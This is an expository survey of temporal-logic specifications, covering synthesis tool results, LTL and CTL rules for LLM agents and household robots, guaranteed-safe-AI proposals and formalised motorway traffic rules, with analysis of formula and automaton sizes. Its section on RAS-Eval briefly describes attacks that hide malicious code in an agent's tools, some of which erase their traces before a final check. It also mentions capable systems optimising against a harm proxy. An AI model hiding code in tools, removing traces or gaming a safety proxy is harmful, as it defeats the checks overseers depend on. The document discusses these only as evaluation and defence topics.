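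In the 2025 contest, each tool had an hour and 160 GB of memory per specification. According to *Natural Synthesis*, ltlsynt won by solving 1,297 of 1,586 specifications (82%), and SemML solved 1,295. SemML would have won without a command-line problem. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) report in *SemML* that it had already ended years of dominance by another tool, Strix, in 2024.

SemML 2.0 does better still. In a test on 1,585 specifications from the same contest, with 30 minutes for each, it decided in 1,412 cases (89%) whether a controller exists, and in 1,375 it produced either a circuit or a proof that no controller exists. All four tools in the test solved 924 of the specifications in under 10 seconds, and none solved the hardest 128.

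Much of SemML's advantage comes from not building the whole automaton. A winning strategy may visit only a small part of it, so SemML builds states gradually and stops once they decide the game. It uses a machine-learning model to choose which states to explore next. A bad choice slows the search but cannot lead to a wrong result. Building only part of the automaton does not help with some large arbiters, for which SemML needs every state, and ltlsynt did better on several of those.

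Using a language model to write the controller avoids the need for a deterministic automaton. A model checker then tests whether the controller satisfies the specification. It can use a nondeterministic automaton and check each guarantee separately.

In the first results, from *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026), GPT-5 had one attempt at each of 433 specifications for which a controller exists. It solved at most 229, while ltlsynt solved 396 within ten minutes each. *Natural Synthesis*, published two months later, used GPT-5.5 with its highest reasoning setting and gave it the model checker's counterexamples. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 competition specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 (92%) after two rounds of corrections. Without reasoning, it solved only 123.

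Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over conventional tools is largest where explicit automata become too big. *Natural Synthesis* set each of 57 templates to the largest parameter value in the competition. The best conventional tools solved 19, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 38. For the completion detector with 27 clients, the paper shows a program of about 20 lines that stores one bit per client and clears all the bits when the last client has finished.

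## Temporal rules written for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have also written temporal specifications for AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, usually by calling a tool such as a search engine, a file editor or a shop's order database. A typical rule is that the agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. The published formulas are about as short as those in the 1999 survey, but many of them contain propositions that are hard to evaluate.

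### Thirty properties of a host agent and its sub-tasks

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a system in which a host agent receives a user's request, works out what the user wants and divides the job into sub-tasks. It passes these to other agents and tools and combines the results. Each sub-task moves through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed".

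Sixteen properties describe the host agent and 14 describe a sub-task's life cycle. All use CTL notation, where A means "on every execution" and E means "on at least one". In the table, AG, AF, AX and EF each count as one operator, and a comparison such as state = READY counts as one proposition. The counts assume a single sub-task.

| Form | Host agent | Life cycle | Symbols | LTL counterpart | States for the negation |
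|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG(p → AF q) | 9 | 6 | 5–7 | G(p → F q) | 2 |
| AG(p → q) | 5 | 3 | 4 | G(p → q) | 2 |
| AG(p → AX q) | 0 | 5 | 5–8 | G(p → X q) | 3 |
| EF p | 2 | 0 | 2 | none | – |

The 30 formulas have between two and eight symbols, with a median of five, the same as in the 1999 survey. Ten have one temporal operator and 20 have two. Half are response properties, compared with 44% in the survey.

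For the first three forms, deleting every A gives an LTL formula with the same meaning, although this does not work for all CTL formulas. The two EF properties are that the system can reach a state where the host agent replies and that it can reach a state where the host agent has a plan. Like the Bosch requirements that something be possible, they have no LTL counterpart. An LTL checker can still test EF p by checking G ¬p, which the system violates exactly when EF p is true.

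The English descriptions of these two properties are stronger than the formulas. They require that reaching such a state be "always possible", which is AG EF p in CTL. A system that answers its first request and then hangs forever satisfies EF p but not AG EF p, and a single check of G ¬p cannot distinguish it from a system that satisfies both.

### Two properties as automata

The property that every user request eventually gets a response has the same form as the worked server example, so its negation has the same two-state automaton. The formula does not link a response to a particular request, so the property holds even if a user sends three requests and then gets one reply. Linking them would take a separate copy of the formula for each request.

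An ordering rule in the collection is that the host agent may respond only after it has started every sub-task. The formula is AG(response → started₁ ∧ … ∧ startedₙ), where startedᵢ becomes true when sub-task i starts and stays true. It has no ordering operator, because the model remembers what has happened. If the model recorded only the moment of each start, the rule for one sub-task would be ¬response W startᵢ. The automaton for its negation still has two states:

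1. The automaton stays in the initial state as long as the sub-task has not started. If a response occurs before the start, it can move to state 2.
2. The violation is complete. This state is accepting, and the automaton stays in it on any input.

Whether the model or the automaton keeps track of past events makes little difference for this rule, but it makes a big difference for the property that the host agent eventually combines the results once every sub-task has returned one. Allegrini and colleagues use a proposition for each sub-task that stays true once its result is in. With ten sub-tasks, the formula has 23 symbols and the automaton for its negation needs two states. If each proposition were true only at the moment its result arrives, the automaton would need 1,024 states to track which results are in. With propositions that stay true, the model tracks these combinations instead,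 and up to 1,024 of them can occur there.

Three life-cycle properties refer to the previous state. One of them, that a sub-task may enter "completed" only from "in progress", is written AG(state = COMPLETED → previous_state = IN PROGRESS). If "previous" means one step earlier, a correct system violates this formula. A completed sub-task stays completed, so one step later its previous state is "completed" as well. The formula is right if "previous" means the last different state. Otherwise it has to single out the moment of entry:

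G((¬completed ∧ X completed) → in_progress)

This version has eight symbols instead of four, and its negation needs three states instead of two.

### Many sub-tasks and many servers

A rule about "every sub-task" expands into one condition per sub-task. For example, one property requires that once the plan is ready, each sub-task eventually starts. For ten sub-tasks, this is G(p → (F s₁ ∧ … ∧ F s₁₀)), which has 32 symbols. A Büchi automaton for the negation needs only 11 states, but one for the formula itself needs at least 1,024, like the one for the robot mission with ten locations to visit in any order.

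The larger number matters when the properties are used together, and Allegrini and colleagues describe them as interdependent. For example, two of them require that every call to another agent or to a tool server eventually get a response. The host agent cannot ensure this on its own, so a proof that every user gets a reply probably has to assume it. With ten servers, the formula to check is

(G(c₁ → F d₁) ∧ … ∧ G(c₁₀ → F d₁₀)) → G(request → F response)

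where cᵢ is a call to server i and dᵢ is its response. The formula has 65 symbols, and the automaton for its negation has at least 2,048 states. It has to record which servers still owe a response and whether the request that will go unanswered has already occurred.

An engineer can avoid this with one helper bit per server, as in GR(1). The formula then has the same form as Gastin and Oddoux's θ₁₀, for which 12 states are enough.

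### Rules for tool calls and household robots

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a program that checks each tool call before the agent makes it. Users write rules in a small language whose five main constructs correspond to short LTL formulas:

| Construct | LTL | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Before | ¬p W q | 4 |
| After | G(p → F q) | 5 |
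| Seq | F(p ∧ F q) | 5 |
| Forall | G(p → q) | 4 |
| Exists | F(p ∧ q) | 4 |

Agent-C's main example is a shop's customer service agent. Before the agent reads an order, it must have successfully looked up the user by email, and the order must exist and belong to that user. The rule has only one ordering operator, but it compares data from two calls. In LTL it would need a separate copy for each order, like the rule about message IDs in the bank study. Agent-C instead translates the rule into first-order logic, which has variables, and passes it to a solver along with the calls made so far.

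The example rule is narrower than the shop's policy. The policy requires identification before the agent proceeds "with any task" and also accepts a name and postcode. The rule covers only one tool and one method of identification. Covering the whole policy would take more rules of this kind or longer conditions, but not deeper nesting of temporal operators.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses LTL to judge what an agent has done. Its benchmark, RAS-Eval, has 200 ordinary tasks with 956 success specifications, about five per task. It also has 800 tasks in which someone attacks the agent, for example by hiding malicious code in a tool. The two formulas the paper works through have four symbols each. One, F(p₀ ∧ p₁), means that the agent at some point reads a file called README.md.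 The other, G(p₂ → p₃), means that whenever the reading tool returns text, that text contains "hello".

RAS-Eval turns each recorded run into a model with a single path and checks it with nuXmv. A check took about 0.30 seconds on average for runs of 22 events and 0.31 seconds for runs of 37, so most of that time was probably spent starting the program. A language model used as a judge took 37 to 59 seconds.

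*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives safety rules for household robots in simulated homes. It prints 13 templates, each with three to eight symbols and with a median of five. Eight use G as their only temporal operator, for example to say that liquids must never be next to electronics. The other five also use F, X or U, as in "if a dangerous appliance is on, it must eventually be off".

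SENTINEL fills in the templates with the objects in a scene, so one template can produce many formulas. In one example, the rule against putting unclean food into a cooker becomes at least six formulas, with two foods and three cookers in the scene. Checking a set of recorded runs took 0.05 seconds for 10 rules, 0.24 seconds for 100 and 1.07 seconds for 500, though the set of 500 included placeholder rules.

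These times are not evidence about the size of Büchi automata, because all three systems check runs, plans or partial runs that already exist, rather than every execution the agent could produce. A checker can evaluate an LTL formula on one recorded run by working through its subformulas, starting with the smallest. This takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the run, and it avoids building an automaton that can be exponentially larger than the formula. Zhan and colleagues explain that exhaustive checking is often infeasible for their robots, partly because realistic homes have too many states and partly because nobody has a usable model of what the language model will do. SENTINEL checks only the runs it samples, so it can miss violations that occur in other runs.

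### From English to a formula

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

Dantas and colleagues also rate how far the evidence can be trusted, using GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Seven of the review's nine principal claims get the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They consider the risk of bias low in 6 of the 38 studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The remaining 6 made no empirical claim to rate.

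SENTINEL reports better results for LTL. Zhan and colleagues gave language models safety rules in English and used Spot to test whether each resulting formula φ was equivalent to the reference formula ψ. The test builds automata for both formulas and their negations, then checks that no execution satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. For example, the rule that a fire source must not be near anything flammable while it is on can be written as G(on → ¬near). If a model omits the condition and writes G ¬near, the formula fails the test, because an execution in which the fire source is near something flammable only while it is off satisfies the reference formula but not the model's.

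The five strongest models translated between 66% and 85% of the rules correctly. At most 2% of their formulas had syntax errors, so nearly all their mistakes were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. Two of the three small models that gave usable answers got almost everything wrong. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The test was easier than translating free text, because the prompt listed the available propositions and the reference formulas came from fixed templates.

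The rules with fewer temporal operators were harder to translate. GPT-5 got 99% of the ordering rules right but only 37% of the rules about forbidden states, most of which need only the operator G. DeepSeek V3.1 got 95% and 79%, respectively. Zhan and colleagues found that conditional prohibitions were the main difficulty, because the model has to identify the condition and attach it to the right objects. The number of temporal operators predicts the size of the automaton well, but apparently not how easily a language model gets the formula right.

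People also make such mistakes. One of SENTINEL's reference rules is that an unplugged appliance must be off until it is plugged in again. The formula is G(unplugged → (off U plugged_in)), which also requires that somebody eventually plug the appliance in. The English rule has no such requirement, so the formula should use the weak until.

Another mistake appears only when two short formulas are combined. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the plan must end with the oven on, but a safety constraint requires that whenever the oven is on, it must eventually be off. No plan can satisfy both. Checking the goal and constraints for consistency would reveal this contradiction, whereas checking plans one at a time only shows that each of them fails.

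In RAS-Eval, a language model wrote the 956 specifications of success, and Fu and colleagues revised 128 of them after spot checks. Most of those 128 were too strict, for example because they required one particular way of doing the task. Allowing several ways requires disjunctions, which lengthen the formula. Fu and colleagues also compared specifications generated by their method with the hand-written checks of an existing benchmark. The two agreed in 95% of cases on whether an attack had succeeded, but in only 85% on whether the agent had completed its task. They explain that security goals are usually narrower and easier to formalise.

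### Judgements hidden in propositions

One property, AG(request → AF intent), has five symbols and requires the host agent to eventually clarify the intent behind every request. The automaton treats "intent" as a single bit. A language model and a dialogue manager determine when the intent is clear, so the property still holds if they misinterpret the user.

Another property allows the host agent to use an outside tool or agent only if that tool or agent has passed validation. The formula, AG(invoke → valid), has four symbols. Validation includes assessing how the tool or agent behaves, and Allegrini and colleagues assume that the module that does this works correctly. Deciding whether an unfamiliar agent is safe to use is much harder than checking that it was validated before it was used.

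Most of the semaphore specification in the 1999 survey was also one condition on a single state, but that condition was written out in the specification's 44 symbols, so a reader could check it. In RAS-Eval, a single proposition can be the result of a shell command that inspects the agent's computer, and the length of the formula doesn't reflect how complicated that command is.

Fu and colleagues measured how much RAS-Eval's results depend on propositions about the state of the computer. With the full specifications, RAS-Eval counted 94% of a set of attacks as successful. When the researchers removed these propositions and kept only those about tool calls, the share fell to 47%. For malicious code hidden inside tools, it fell from 100% to zero. When RAS-Eval checked the computer's state only at the end of a run, the overall share was 74%, because some attacks had removed their traces by then.

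The rules are also short because researchers left out some that would have been long. Zhan and colleagues exclude time limits because current household simulators do not track time accurately enough. Their example is that an oven must be off within ten minutes of being switched on. With steps of one second, the LTL formula has 1,804 symbols and its negation needs 602 states, compared with five symbols and two states for the rule that the oven must eventually be off. Allegrini and colleagues likewise require only that calls to other agents eventually get a response, although they mention timeouts as one way a call can end. Their retry rule uses the proposition "the retry policy permits", which would have to include a count of earlier attempts if the policy sets a maximum.

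## Safety specifications for provably safe AI, with traffic rules as the nearest example

The rules for today's agents cover single tool calls or household hazards, and the tools mostly apply them to runs that already exist. A more ambitious proposal is to prove in advance that an AI system will not have unacceptable effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

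- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

This resembles model checking, except that the model must also cover the system's surroundings, which often include people. If the specification is a temporal formula, its automaton can grow for the usual reasons. But no complete specification of this kind appears to exist. The paper's eight examples describe their specifications in a few words of English. The one for a household robot is to do chores and navigate safely around people so that nobody is harmed. The nearest case with actual formulas is traffic law.

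### What a specification could look like

In the paper's formal definition, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy, where the policy is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The number could be the probability that the policy never causes an accident. A specification can therefore include a temporal formula, with a limit on the probability that the formula holds.

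Dalrymple and colleagues suggest languages such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the probabilistic counterpart of CTL. In PCTL, P≤0.001(F harm) means that the probability that harm ever occurs is at most 0.001. Like CTL, PCTL needs no Büchi automaton. Most methods need a deterministic automaton if the brackets contain a longer LTL formula. For F harm, a deterministic automaton has only two states, one before any harm and one after.

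Specifications may also compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently, and they may use neural networks as predicates for concepts that are hard to define by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts). Hand-written specifications of limited properties are at level 3. At level 5, AI systems write the specification in parts that humans audit, and at level 6, people write comprehensive specifications by hand.

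Engineers routinely write specifications for limited properties, such as that a robot avoids collisions. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in real applications. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

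ARIA has since stopped the programme's machine-learning phase. Dalrymple, who now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team, explained the decision in an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of applications in which software controls physical processes. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

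Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It describes specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic and counterfactual queries, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Such a limit involves two probabilities instead of one, but the temporal formula in each can still be F harm.

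The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its theory teams are developing languages for such specifications. The thesis does not contain a finished specification for any AI system.

### Nine rules for German motorways

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered by priority. Each rule can have its own form, such as a temporal formula, a probability limit or an automaton. Much of the rulebook's content already exists as traffic law, and several groups have translated parts of that law into temporal logic.

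In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalized rules for German motorways. They combined the traffic code with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. The paper prints nine formulas in metric temporal logic. The first is about keeping a safe distance, and with shortened names it reads:

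G((same_lane(e, o) ∧ ahead(o, e) ∧ ¬O[0,3 s](cut_in(o, e) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, e))) → safe_distance(e, o))

Here e is the autonomous car and o is another vehicle. O[0,3 s] means "at some point in the last three seconds", and P means "in the previous state", so the condition cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in is true at the moment the other vehicle starts to cut in. The formula requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in the same lane, except that it has three seconds to restore the distance after that vehicle cuts in.

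The formula has 14 symbols. Five are predicates (cut_in appears twice) and nine are operators, three of them temporal. The predicates contain a good deal of arithmetic. For example, the safe distance is the car's braking distance minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the car covers during its 0.3-second reaction time. With the paper's braking values, two vehicles travelling at 108 km/h need a gap of about 11 metres.

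The following table lists the sizes of the nine formulas, counting every occurrence of a predicate. The last column gives a number of states that is enough for an automaton for the formula's negation, if each predicate counts as one proposition and a step lasts 0.1 seconds.

| Rule | Predicates | Temporal operators | Symbols | States for the negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 5 | 3 | 14 | 62 |
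| Do not brake unnecessarily | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Keep to the speed limits | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Do not stop | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 13 | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| Do not turn around or reverse | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Leave room for an emergency lane | 13 | 1 | 29 | 2 |
| Leave the right lane free for entering vehicles | 6 | 3 | 16 | 5 |

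The median formula length is eight symbols, compared with five in the 1999 survey. In seven of the nine formulas, G is the only temporal operator, so the automaton for the negation has two states regardless of the number of predicates. The automaton for the first rule has 62 states because of the three-second exception, and would need only two without it.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the formulas on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% of the vehicles kept a safe distance and 78% obeyed the speed limits. At least 94% obeyed each of the other rules tested, but only 37% obeyed all the rules tested. The recordings had no access ramps, so the researchers tested the rule about entering vehicles on a separate scenario. These tests show whether the formulas give sensible results for real driving, but not how hard it would be to verify a car's controller,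 because the researchers checked recorded drives rather than everything a car could do.

Rules for intersections are longer. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, gives five formulas. The one for traffic lights has 42 symbols because it has separate cases for turning left, going straight and turning right. Two others are longer still in full, but the paper omits some combinations of the two vehicles' turning directions.

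The researchers tested the intersection rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. In the recordings, about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule, and most violators rolled slowly past the line or stopped slightly beyond it. In the simulations, about 18% broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping a little too late. The five formulas do not cover pedestrians, cyclists, buses or signals from police officers, so a full set of rules for intersections would be considerably larger.

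### Rules about every vehicle

The safe-distance formula covers only one other vehicle, but the car must obey it for every vehicle within sensor range. As with the bank's message IDs, LTL needs a separate copy of the formula for each vehicle, so a tool has to fix the number of vehicles first. One car among n vehicles needs n − 1 copies. If every vehicle has to obey the rule, each ordered pair needs a copy, for a total of n(n − 1), or about n². With 20 vehicles there are 380 copies, and their conjunction has 5,699 symbols.

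Some rules involve more than two vehicles. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) lists how many other vehicles each rule depends on in earlier formalizations. Keeping a safe distance depends on one other vehicle, and changing lanes safely depends on two. A lane-change rule for all 20 vehicles would have 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 copies.

As long as the copies are requirements joined by "and", a checker can check them one at a time, using the same small automaton for each. If the vehicles are interchangeable in the model, checking a single copy is enough.

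When the copies are assumptions, they must all be in one formula, as with fairness conditions. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the car never collides with anyone as long as the other drivers keep their distance. Each copy of the safe-distance rule has to track how long ago a cut-in began, which takes up to 61 states with steps of 0.1 seconds. Three independent copies can have up to 61³, or about 227,000, combinations of states. Without the cut-in exception, each copy would be a condition on a single time step, and even hundreds of copies would add no states to the automaton.

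Requiring a property of some component can take a larger automaton than requiring it of every component. Suppose a system has ten backup controllers and at least one of them must never fail. The formula is G ok₁ ∨ … ∨ G ok₁₀. Its negation is a conjunction of ten "eventually" formulas, so the automaton for the negation needs 1,024 states. If at least one controller must work at any given moment, but not necessarily the same one, the formula is G(ok₁ ∨ … ∨ ok₁₀) and two states are enough.

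Quantifiers can also be hidden inside predicates. In the motorway rules, a vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are travelling at no more than 10 km/h. With 20 vehicles, there are 969 ways to choose three of the other 19, and writing out the condition for every choice takes about 17,000 symbols. The rule against driving faster than traffic to the left uses this predicate and two similar ones twice each. Writing it out in full would lengthen it from 27 symbols to more than 100,000, but the automaton for its negation would still have two states.

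A consistency check needs all the rules together. Traffic law is worth checking because its rules can conflict, as Esterle and colleagues found with two German priority rules. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge in turn. The traffic code does not make either rule an exception to the other.

### Whether AI specifications would stay short

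The best source for the view that they would is Dalrymple and colleagues' list of tasks that need no complex specification. It includes computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. The paper gives no formulas for these, but short ones seem sufficient:

| Requirement | Formula | Symbols |
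|---|---|---|
| No login without credentials | G(login → credentials) | 4 |
| No synthesis of a given pathogen | G ¬pathogen | 3 |
| No computing outside the permitted area | G(running → inside) | 4 |

The automaton for each negation has two states. A list of a thousand pathogens would give a thousand such formulas, which a checker can verify one at a time.

People also have a reason to keep specifications readable. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will need to understand and audit carefully. This should favour short formulas, but that is an inference, since Ammann makes no prediction about length in the thesis.

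Traffic law is the best evidence for the opposite view, because even simple rules have many exceptions. In Germany, drivers may overtake only on the left. Esterle and colleagues list six exceptions, for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, deceleration lanes, built-up areas and two kinds of dense traffic. They merge the two dense-traffic exceptions and add the negation of each exception to the rule's premise. Each exception adds three symbols, so a rule of the form G(p → q) grows from four symbols to 19 with five exceptions. The automaton for the negated rule still has two states as long as every exception depends only on the current situation. An exception that depends on the past, like the three seconds after a cut-in, adds states.

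A specification for general-purpose AI would probably need more exceptions than one for driving. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simple substitute for "harm" may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it. The specification may therefore have to be very accurate, which probably means adding conditions whenever someone finds a case it gets wrong.

Covering many kinds of harm would also lengthen the specification, but it doesn't have to enlarge the automaton. Each "never" statement can be checked separately. Even a single limit on the probability that any of k harms ever occurs, P≤0.001(F(h₁ ∨ … ∨ hₖ)), needs only a two-state automaton.

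Deadlines are more of a problem, as they are in industrial requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of simple tasks includes AI hardware that stops working after a fixed time. If the limit is 30 days and a step lasts one second, the automaton has to count about 2.6 million steps, unless the model contains a clock.

Assumptions about the surroundings could also lengthen the formula and, like those about other drivers, multiply the states of its automaton. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that allows a set of possible human behaviours. This keeps the assumptions out of the formula but makes the model larger.

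Software may also generate specifications that no person would write. For example, FRET produced a formula of about 175 symbols for a property that needs nine. Language models can now draft formulas from ordinary English, and *TR2MTL* (2024) uses such models to translate traffic rules. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements five times each, producing 450 formulas. They conclude that such models are becoming useful assistants for formalization.

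In both cases, the models translate rules that people have written, so people still largely determine how much each formula has to express. That limit would disappear if AI systems also decided what to require, as they might at level 5 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Specifications would then probably be longer, but this is also an inference, since none of these sources measures their length.

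### Defining harm inside the model

A formula such as G ¬harm is short because harm is defined elsewhere. The intersection rules do the same on a small scale with the predicate "does not endanger the other vehicle", which counts as one symbol but stands for a formula of 14 symbols with two time limits. Maierhofer and colleagues note that in logics without time, people writing specifications need workarounds such as hiding temporal information inside predicates.

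A small example shows what happens to the complexity. Suppose harm means that a factory worker breathes fumes above a safe limit for three steps in a row. An engineer can add a monitor to the model, with four states:

1. The worker is not exposed.
2. The worker has been exposed for one step.
3. The worker has been exposed for two steps in a row.
4. The worker has been exposed for three steps in a row. The proposition "harm" is now true, and the monitor stays in this state.

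From each of the first three states, a step with exposure leads to the next state and a step without it leads back to the first.

The checker combines the model, the monitor and the two-state automaton for F harm. If the model has a million states, there are up to 8 million combinations, of which at most 5 million are reachable if the automaton is deterministic, because it then leaves its first state only when harm has occurred. The engineer could instead put the definition into the formula, as G ¬(e ∧ X e ∧ XX e), where e means that the worker is exposed. This formula has ten symbols instead of three, but the automaton for its negation has four states, so the product has at most 4 million states. Keeping the definition in the monitor therefore shortens the formula without reducing the search.

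With several workers, the short formula can make the search much larger. If harm means that any of ten workers has been exposed for three steps in a row, the model needs a monitor for each worker. Before any harm occurs, each monitor can be in one of three states, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. If the definition is in the formula instead, the automaton for the negation can guess which worker will be harmed and track only that one. It needs 22 states: an initial state, an accepting state and two counting states for each worker.

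The engineer can avoid the larger number by checking each worker separately with a single monitor, but someone has to read the definition of harm to see whether this is possible, because the formula G ¬harm doesn't show it. A symbolic checker also helps because it can store the ten monitors in 20 bits.

Real definitions of harm would be more demanding. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss one in which an action causes harm if it leads to a worse outcome than a default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. For example, if a medical AI chooses a drug and the patient ends up worse off than usual, the choice counts as harm only if another option would have turned out better.

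One execution is not enough to decide this, because it does not show what the alternative action would have led to. One way to find out is to run a second copy of the world model alongside the first, with the alternative action and the same outside events. Together, the two copies can have up to the square of the original number of states, so a model with a million states would have up to a trillion pairs, although many may be unreachable. Dalrymple and colleagues do not calculate this increase in states, but they call applying their definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

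If the predicate is a neural network whose output depends only on the current state, it adds no states to the product, but the verifier still has to reason about the network. If the network has memory, that memory also becomes part of the state.

Ammann's programme aims to have AI systems look for certificates instead of searching such products state by state. Certificates are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. For G ¬harm, a certificate can be a function that assigns a number to every state. The number must be at most zero at the start and positive wherever harm occurs, and no step may lead from a state with a number of zero or less to one with a positive number. With the fume monitor in the model, the function must also depend on the monitor's state, because a worker already exposed for two steps is one step from harm, while an unexposed worker is three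 steps away.
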